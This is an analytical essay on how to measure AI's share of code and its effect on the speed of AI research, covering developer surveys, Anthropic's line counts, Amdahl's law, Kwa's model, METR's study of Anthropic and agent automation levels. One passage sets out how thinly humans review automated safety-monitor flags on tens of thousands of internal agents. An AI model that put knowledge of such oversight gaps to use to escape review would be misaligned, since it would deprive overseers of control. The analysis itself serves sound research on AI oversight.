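Surveys rely on memory, but they can cover private code, which the other methods cannot. The 42% average for 2025 comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which asked what share of people's code AI had "generated or significantly assisted". Of the 1,149 respondents, 979 answered this question. The survey ran in October 2025 and included only people who had used AI at work in the past year, which pushes the average up. If one developer in ten had never used AI, the average for all developers would be about 38%. Sonar has since summarised the result as AI accounting for 42% of committed code, which overstates the finding by leaving out "assisted".

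JetBrains, which makes programming tools, separated the two ideas. For JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), it asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 how the code they had produced for work in the previous month divided into three kinds:

- "Fully generated by AI agents": 47% on average
- "Written by you with some AI assistance": 38%
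- "Fully written by you without any AI assistance": 27%

These averages add up to 112% because people chose from bands such as 1–20%, and JetBrains used the middle of each band. A developer whose true split was 90%, 5% and 5% would be recorded as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%. Scaling the three averages down to total 100% gives roughly 42%, 34% and 24%.

The scaled figure of 42% for agents matches Sonar's number only by coincidence. Sonar's measure is closest to the sum of the first two kinds, about 76%. AI use clearly grew between the surveys, but not necessarily from 42% to 76%, because JetBrains counted "some" assistance while Sonar counted only significant assistance, and the two companies surveyed different groups.

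Managers may give different answers from programmers. EconoTimes reported a 2026 survey for the software company New Relic in which 67% of 200 American technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%. They worked at larger companies that already used AI in software engineering, and the question included code that AI had "significantly refactored" (reorganised).

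The Sonar and JetBrains surveys also average over people, whereas a company's code share is usually an average over lines. Suppose one developer produces 9,000 lines, 90% of them with AI, and another produces 1,000 lines, 10% of them with AI. The average of their answers is 50%, but AI's share of their combined lines is 82%. If heavy users of agents produce more code, as seems likely, surveys will understate AI's share of lines.

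In newer data from JetBrains, 32–35% of developers in East Asia, including China, said that agents generated more than 80% of their code, against about 16% in Europe and the UK. The 2024 classifier had put China well behind France and Germany. JetBrains measured heavy use and the classifier measured average share, so this doesn't prove that the order has reversed. But an official who still relied on the 12% figure for China would probably be badly misinformed.

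### The laboratories' private code

A state worried about automated AI research needs to know about a handful of laboratories. Their research code is private, so outsiders cannot run classifiers on it or count its labels. Some laboratories publish part of their software, but they choose which part. Even a survey that questioned one in every thousand programmers would, on average, include only two from a laboratory that employs 2,000, and it would not normally identify their employer.

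National figures are also a poor substitute, because a laboratory can change much faster than the programmers around it. At the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions by American contributors to public projects. Anthropic says that AI's share of its merged code was in the low single digits at around the same time. By May 2026 that share was more than 80%, while developers in JetBrains' survey reported that agents wrote an average of 47% of their code. Anthropic's early figure may leave out autocomplete, which would exaggerate the contrast. Even so, AI's share at the company seems to have gone from below the national level to far above it in about fifteen months, and public code alone would not have shown the change.

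Daniotti and colleagues point out that their US estimate resembles the shares that Google and Microsoft were claiming. This is only weak evidence that public code can be used to estimate the share in company code, because the measures differ. Google's figure was for checked-in code that involved accepted AI suggestions, and Microsoft's was a rough range for some of its projects. The evidence is weaker still for a laboratory with its own unreleased models and a strong reason to use them.

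A government can reasonably infer from national figures that capable coding agents are available in a country and that its programmers know how to use them. To estimate the share inside a particular laboratory, it would need the laboratory's own records, which it could get only through disclosure, inspection or espionage.

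## What a code share implies for the speed of research

Even if a government learned from a laboratory's records that AI wrote exactly 90% of its merged code, it would not know the *research speedup*, meaning how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. Redwood Research writes in its analysis of Dario Amodei's forecast that nobody knows how to convert the share of code AI writes into a speedup for engineers.

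The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed partly because some lines take far more work than others. One reader of the Redwood Research analysis imagined a company with nine simple web applications, written entirely by AI, and one codebase of valuable algorithms, written mostly by hand. If all ten are the same size, AI's share is about 90%, but people are still doing the hardest programming. Another reader had heard from an Anthropic employee that most of the work was in the 10% that AI didn't write. This is hearsay, but the situation it describes is ordinary.

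"Speedup" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it through a hypothetical trade in which a company gives up all AI assistance and its staff do everything X times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The X at which the company would be indifferent to the trade is the *serial labour acceleration*, or *researcher uplift*. Having X times as many employees would be worth much less than having staff who work X times faster. A simpler measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, but a reader of Redwood Research objected that this ignores how AI changes the work a company takes on, since staff without AI would have skipped some of those tasks.

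### Amdahl's law

Even a large gain in coding speed has a limited effect on the speed of research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 3 hours. The other work still takes 70 hours, so the whole project takes 73 hours and is about 1.37 times faster.

In general, if coding took a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k* of its old time. The speedup is therefore:

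speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

This is *Amdahl's law*, which comes from computer design. The parts of a process that have not been accelerated limit its overall speedup. As *k* grows, the coding term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). With *f* at 0.3, the speedup stays below 1.43 even if coding takes no time.

| Share of time once spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
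|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Estimating how much AI coding speeds up research requires knowing how much time coding used to take and how much faster it has become. A code share measures neither. It might help estimate the second, but only if the analyst also knows how much human time AI-written code still takes.

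### How a 90% share can save no time

People have to tell an agent what to write, read the result and repair it when it is wrong. Let *s* be AI's share of the code, and let *c* be the human time that an AI-written line takes, as a fraction of the time needed to write it by hand. If the team needs the same code as before and every line is equally hard, then:

k = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s × c)

With a 90% share, and coding at 30% of the original workload, the results are:

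| Human time per AI-written line, compared with writing it by hand | Speedup of coding | Speedup of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.37 |
| A quarter | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| Half | 1.8 | 1.16 |
| The same | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| A fifth more | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The code share is 90% in every row. In the fourth row, the team spends all the time it saved on typing supervising the AI, so it works no faster than before. In the last row, AI has slowed the team down.

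The top row also rests on the optimistic assumption that the remaining 10% of lines take an average amount of time to write. If those lines took half the coding time before AI, AI could at most double the speed of coding, which would make the whole project 1.18 times faster.

Programmers may not notice when one of the bottom rows applies to them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026), the open-source developers who took part thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

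That result is too old to apply to today's agents, and repeating the trial has become difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were leaving some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. A trial without those people and tasks will miss many of the largest gains.

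Code review doesn't always take human time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that on the team that builds Claude Code, where Claude writes roughly 90% of the code, one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Most of those rounds presumably happened without human involvement. Still, Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that human review had become a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and described this as a sign of Amdahl's law.

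### Computing power as a second limit

The speed of research also depends on computing power. A team that codes its experiments twice as quickly but has the same number of chips will soon have a queue of experiments waiting to run.

In the *Mythos* post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the effect with a formula in which research depends on both labour and computing power:

pace of AI R&D = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment computing power)^0.45

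If researchers become four times as fast and computing power stays the same, AI research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt then makes a second correction, because AI research, meaning the search for better methods, accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly provide. Overall progress is therefore (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast. On these assumptions, researchers would have to become about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

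The exponents are a judgement, and Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, a fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.1. With the central value, the 1.37-fold uplift from the Amdahl example would speed up AI progress by only about 13%.

Anthropic puts even more weight on computing power. In April 2026 it published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff were already using. Anthropic wrote that technical staff had reported an average productivity uplift of about 4x, but that the overall speed of progress had less than doubled, partly because promising ideas have to be tested at scale. It estimated that doubling that speed would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one observed.

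That would mean an uplift of about 40. If progress rises as a simple power of uplift, the exponent would have to be about 0.19 for a 40x uplift to double the pace, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by only 1.3 times. Redwood Research argues that a true 40x uplift would do much more than double the pace. It suggests that staff may have answered the survey with general impressions that don't correspond to any precise kind of uplift. This is plausible, since a government taking "4x" literally would get very different answers from the two calculations.

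### Eight times as many lines

Anthropic has published one number that is more informative than its code share. It reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The introduction to Anthropic's report instead gives the comparison period as 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and then began to climb, so including the earlier years matters little, but including 2025 would raise the baseline. The word "typical" is also imprecise. Kwa takes the figure to be total code divided by the number of contributors, an average that a few very prolific people could pull up.

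AI's share of the code at Anthropic rose because engineers now merge eight times as much as in 2024, not because other code shrank. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost none of them from Claude, and now merges 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, that is 640 lines, which leaves 160 that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude, or 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. A company whose engineers still merged 100 lines a day, 80 of them from AI, would report the same share with no extra output.

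The 1.6 is an upper estimate, because Anthropic gave its code share as "more than 80%". At a share of 87.5%, the remaining lines would equal the 2024 total, and at a higher share they would fall below it. People also didn't type all of the remaining lines. If they typed only 5% of the merged lines, that would be 40 lines a day, well under half of what they typed before. Engineers therefore probably aren't typing more than they used to, and the calculation doesn't show that they are.

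Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by May 2026, though they didn't all agree.

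### The staff poll

To back up the line count, Anthropic cites a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which was meant to exclude work they took on because AI had made it easy.

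Even these estimates were lower than the growth in code. According to Kwa's account of Anthropic's chart, code per person in that quarter was already 5.8 times the old level. The comparison is rough because the poll covered research teams, while the chart covers everyone who contributes code.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than the poll suggests. Respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. But Anthropic considers it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

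Greenblatt was much more sceptical of the similar survey result in the Mythos system card. In a Redwood Research post, he complained that the public knew almost nothing about how the question was worded or how long people spent on it. His own low-confidence guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

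People outside Anthropic gave lower estimates when asked about the value of their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied this value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains.

A foreign government can't repeat a poll or question the respondents, so a poll gives it weak evidence. The line count is at least a measurement, which is why Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from it.

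### Kwa's model

In July 2026, Kwa asked how much more research an Anthropic employee could be producing if each one merged eight times as much code. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them. The model starts from these assumptions:

- A line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line was before AI.
- Researchers used to spend half their time coding.
- AI gives no help with anything else.
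- People divide their time between coding and other work in whatever way produces the most research.

Anthropic's code share is not among the inputs.

The simplest version uses a *Cobb-Douglas* function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. With equal weights on the two kinds of work, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by √8, or 2.83. More generally:

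researcher uplift = M^β

Here *M* is the growth in code, and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding.

This is much higher than the speedup under Amdahl's law, which would be 1.78 if coding took up half of a project's time and became eight times faster. The results differ because Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of code and gains nothing from more, while Cobb-Douglas assumes that extra code always helps somewhat. For example, a researcher might write a simulation to settle a question that would otherwise have taken a week of thought.

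Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At zero, the two inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, where more of one is useless without the other. Cobb-Douglas corresponds to a value of 1. At high values the inputs can largely replace each other, like gas and electric heating. Kwa's general formula is:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*U* is researcher uplift, and *g* is how much faster people code. When σ is zero, the equation reduces to Amdahl's law, with *β* as *f* and *g* as *k*.

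Nobody outside Anthropic can observe the coding speedup, *g*, but the growth in code, *M*, constrains it, because M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1). For each value of σ, Kwa finds the *g* that would have produced exactly eight times as much code, then calculates the uplift, *U*.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speedup per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
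| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people will do less coding as it gets faster, so code could have grown eightfold only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free a great deal of time for other things. If code is a good substitute, people will spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest gain in coding speed is enough to explain the eightfold growth. The smaller share of time spent coding in the first case roughly offsets the larger gain in speed.

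The effect of σ on the answer nearly cancels out only because Anthropic's figure for *M*, 8, happens to be close to *e*², or about 7.39.

Kwa also considers a more realistic version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run. In one case, half of coding time before AI went to low-stakes code. AI makes writing that code 22.6 times faster, but writing high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster. Most of the new lines are then low-stakes, and uplift falls to 2.49. Uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66 across the cases Kwa finds plausible.

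Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The uplift could be higher, since the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI made all other research work just 1.3 times faster. But under Greenblatt's formula for computing power, an uplift of 2.5 would make AI progress about 1.4 times as fast, so Kwa's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the pace has less than doubled.

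### Objections to the model

The assumption that a new line is worth as much as an old one is the easiest to attack, because AI tends to write long code. Kwa found that ten developers in METR's early trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold growth to 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

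One commenter on Kwa's post guessed that AI might use 1.5 to 2 times as many lines as a person for the same function, counting extra tests and explanatory text. Someone replied in agreement but gave a wider range, from 1.25 to 2.5 times, and suggested having an AI delete as many useless lines as possible from samples of human and AI code to see which shrank more.

Kwa's best defence is the timing. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025, and the newer models did not seem much wordier, so verbosity probably explains little of the growth after that. This argument is fairly convincing for this period, though it doesn't rule out that people stopped trimming the code once there was too much to read.

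Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. Rush suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of the remaining code might have very little value. On those assumptions, real code output would have grown only about 2.7-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55.

Another commenter attacked the assumption that people use their time well. Kwa reasons that Anthropic's staff would not have written eight times as much code unless it was useful, so code must be able to replace other work to some degree. A sceptic could reply that if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, at most twice as much code would be useful. An eightfold increase would then mean that people are writing a lot of code that research doesn't need, perhaps because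 it is fun, as Kwa acknowledges, or because lines of code are an easy way to look productive. The line count alone isn't enough to tell which side is right.

The same commenter pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code is probably for products such as Claude Code. Writing it may be well worth an engineer's time because it brings in customers, but it does little to speed up research. Kwa concedes that research would speed up less if the gains were concentrated outside it. Anthropic hasn't published the eightfold figure separately for its research teams, which may be the most serious gap in the evidence.

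Kwa's result also depends heavily on the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time, which Kwa calls uncertain and keeps fixed for simplicity. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is above 2 only if coding used to take more than a third of the time, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

| How much of the eightfold growth is real | Growth in useful code | Uplift if coding took 50% of time | Uplift if coding took 30% of time |
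|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Adjusted for verbosity of 1.83 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Adjusted as Rush suggests | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The choice of row affects the estimate about as much as the choice of column, and both affect it far more than the elasticity that takes up most of Kwa's analysis. If AI helps only with code, the uplift seems more likely to be somewhat below Kwa's 2.5 than above it, because nearly all the known problems with counting lines push the estimate up. AI's help with other research tasks could make up some of the difference.

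### Cheap code and low-value code

Several of these objections rest on the same economic argument, that when something takes much less effort to produce, people start using it for purposes that weren't worth the effort before. In Redwood Research's October 2025 analysis, Greenblatt gave this as the main reason for guessing that a 90% code share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive.

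Suppose a researcher could build ten small tools, each taking ten hours by hand. Two of them would save 20 hours each, and the other eight would save 2 hours each. Without AI, only the first two are worth building, so the researcher spends 20 hours to save 40. With AI, each tool takes one hour, so all ten are worth building, and the researcher spends 10 hours to save 56.

There is now five times as much code, all of it written by AI, but the hours saved have risen by only 40%. The net gain has risen from 20 hours to 46. Of those 26 extra hours, 18 come from spending less time building the two good tools, and only 8 come from the other eight tools, which make up four fifths of the code.

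A reader of the Redwood Research analysis objected that merged code has to pass review, so the quality of Anthropic's code would have to have collapsed for the gain to be so small. The reader expected at least a fourfold gain if AI wrote 90% of committed code. However, code can be well written and still not matter much, like the eight lesser tools in the example, which might pass any review.

Other readers gave real examples of such code. One had seen software, apparently written by AI, in which three quarters of the functions offered to other programs went unused. Another said that comments, cautious error handling and tests could be five times as long as the code that did the job, but thought they had some value. Kwa described colleagues at METR redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

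Low-value code still has some value, and Kwa offers a way to set a minimum. If AI makes a tool 25 times faster to build, a sensible person will build it only if it is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the same amount of hand-written code. Kwa suggests that barely useful code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

Some of the extra work done with AI is worth far more than the rest. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done it without AI. Those fixes may add fewer merged lines than one unused dashboard.

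## What direct evidence on research automation shows

Estimating research speed from lines of code requires guessing how much those lines are worth. Several newer measurements avoid that guess by tracking research more directly, for example how quickly a company's models improve or how much of the work AI does under light supervision. The most detailed ones come from inside Anthropic, so analysts can compare them with the share of Anthropic's code written by AI in roughly the same months.

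### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes closest to an outside measurement of a research speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study between 12 August and 29 October. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The evaluators never tried the unreleased models themselves and, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, didn't ask to.

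Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The research group Epoch AI designed it, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

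The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as its assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects the uncertainty.

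METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers, and the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the two sets of scores aren't quite comparable.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From the public models alone, which are normally all a foreign government sees, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at the old pace.

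METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in model improvement. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Models are then improving about 1.7 times as fast as they would without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). If the pace has risen only to 1.4, they are improving about 1.3 times as fast. Both rough estimates are slightly low because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period.

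The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no agreed view. They did agree that they felt faster, and in informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

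METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. Anthropic therefore seems to have nearly doubled its pace while people were still running the important work. A state that wanted to know about both speed and autonomy would need to measure them separately.

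### What the public could not check

The evidence that Anthropic redacted included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain how to combine it. If Anthropic had published everything, other experts could have debated the evidence, though given this uncertainty they would not have settled the matter.

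Bot Mutiny lists further limits. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR was candid about all of this, and none of it suggests the conclusion is wrong, but readers have to take the judgement largely on trust.

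The study revealed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had "not yet" accelerated its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

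Such small differences matter when a threshold is nearby. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Experts at METR and Anthropic could thus disagree about whether the company had crossed a threshold, even with access to the same internal data.

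### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic measures automation by how independently AI works, using a scale from Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. They drew up the list from published research and brainstorming and present it as a first attempt.

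Epoch AI's researchers based their task-by-task approach to tracking automation on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and skills in roughly 1,000 occupations. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that they wanted to track individual tasks because existing forecasts relied on proxies chosen partly for being easy to measure. The share of code written by AI is also a proxy chosen partly for that reason.

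| Automation level | Description | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement | People do the whole task |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI assists | People do the task with lighter help from AI |
| AL3 | AI collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and people make the decisions and fit the parts together |
| AL4 | AI leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve |
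| AL5 | Full autonomy | AI does the task with no human involvement |

The descriptions of AL3 and AL4 come from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. AI may write every line of code at both levels, but the researcher's role differs. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a new order for the training data improves a small model's mathematics. At AL3, the researcher asks an agent for a script to reorder the data, looks at the script, asks for a training run, looks at the results and then asks for a chart. At AL4, the researcher asks the agent to find out whether reordering helps, corrects it once or twice and approves the finished report.

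Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's measure of research automation in September 2026, along with measures of how people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, chat messages and other documents, and arranged them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

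In August 2026, AI led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, one level below the AI-led work that attracted the headlines.

Because so much of the work is graded AL3, the 26% is sensitive to small differences in judgement. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which written records may not show. If a slightly more generous grader moved an eighth of the AL3 work up a level, the share that AI leads would rise from 26% to 34%. The concentration at AL3 could also make the change since February look more abrupt than it was, because a large group of tasks might cross the line within a few months if people loosened their supervision a little across many tasks.

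The figures also call for caution because Claude is grading its own role and Anthropic picked the categories. A sample of written records will probably miss some of the thinking and conversation in which people choose a direction, which is the work AI leads least. But a company trying to look impressive would be unlikely to publish a figure of zero for full autonomy, and grading errors alone would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. It would help to have independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, as Anthropic plans.

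Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. The data can't support much confidence in the second date, because the tasks that AI already leads are presumably the easier ones to hand over, and nothing has reached AL5 yet, so there is no trend at that level to extend.

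The scale also doesn't show how carefully people check what AI does. Pistillo and colleagues examine this using Anthropic's figures on safety monitoring. Automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand records of agents' work, or about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million records a week, of which human safety reviewers read roughly one in every one to two million. Engineers also look at the work they have asked for, and the figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. Even so, "people supervise" can mean very thin supervision when about 30,000 agents are working at once, as they were at Anthropic in August.

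### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI has published a measure of how much its agents work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026, which means agents did 85% of the combined workdays.

One advantage of this ratio over code share is that it has no maximum, so it can keep rising to 20 or 200 after code share reaches 100%. It also includes work that produces no code, such as reading results or looking for the cause of a failure.

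But the ratio measures effort, which may achieve little. A day an agent spends on a hopeless idea adds as much to the ratio as a day spent on a good one. The ratio may also include time agents spend waiting. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person. If OpenAI's agents waited as much and its figure included the waiting, 5.7 workdays would contain only 1.1 workdays of activity.

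A single large project can also greatly raise the ratio. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays. An organisation with 1,000 researchers, each working 20 days a month, has 20,000 human workdays in a month, so a project of that size would add 5.5 to its ratio for the month. A ratio of 5.7 would nearly double, even if nobody had changed how they did the rest of their research.

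### Extra code that waits for review

The best evidence on what happens after AI writes more code comes from ordinary companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 firms using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

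The study uses the fact that firms adopted AI tools at different times, through a method called *staggered difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in a firm that has just adopted a tool with the change over the same months in firms that have not. If code output grew by 40% in the first group and by 10% in the second, the study would attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to the tool. The method assumes that output would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. Chen and Stratton argue that legal approval, security checks and trials delay adoption by very different amounts, for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, although a firm with ambitious plans might push for faster legal approval.

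Coding agents raised the number of lines added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older assistants, which only suggest code, had smaller effects (12%, 9% and 5%), and only the effect on commits was statistically significant. The study counts everyone at a firm that has adopted a tool, including engineers who never open it, so the effect on regular users is probably larger.

The firms did not finish correspondingly more software. Chen and Stratton measured output by the tasks and projects that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a common tool for tracking work. Agents had a small effect on both that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. A shift to bigger tasks could have hidden a real gain, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. The average prediction did not rise.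 Job cuts don't obviously explain the gap either, since employment showed no significant change, but the estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

Much of the extra code was held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Faster coding moved the bottleneck to review, as Amdahl's law would predict. The study doesn't measure the share of code written by AI, but a firm in this position could truthfully report that AI wrote far more of its code than a year earlier while delivering little more software.

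An AI laboratory has better models than these firms and staff who know them well, and it can automate part of the review. Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. This would save people some work, but a reviewer that misses two thirds of the serious bugs can't yet replace them. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is also far outside anything in the Jellyfish data, so the 12% limit is little guide to how much Anthropic gained. The study is still useful for judging laboratories because it shows, across hundreds of firms, that code can increase without an equal increase in output.

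### Choosing the next step

Research also requires judgement about what to try, which Anthropic has tested separately from the ability to carry out instructions. To test execution, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

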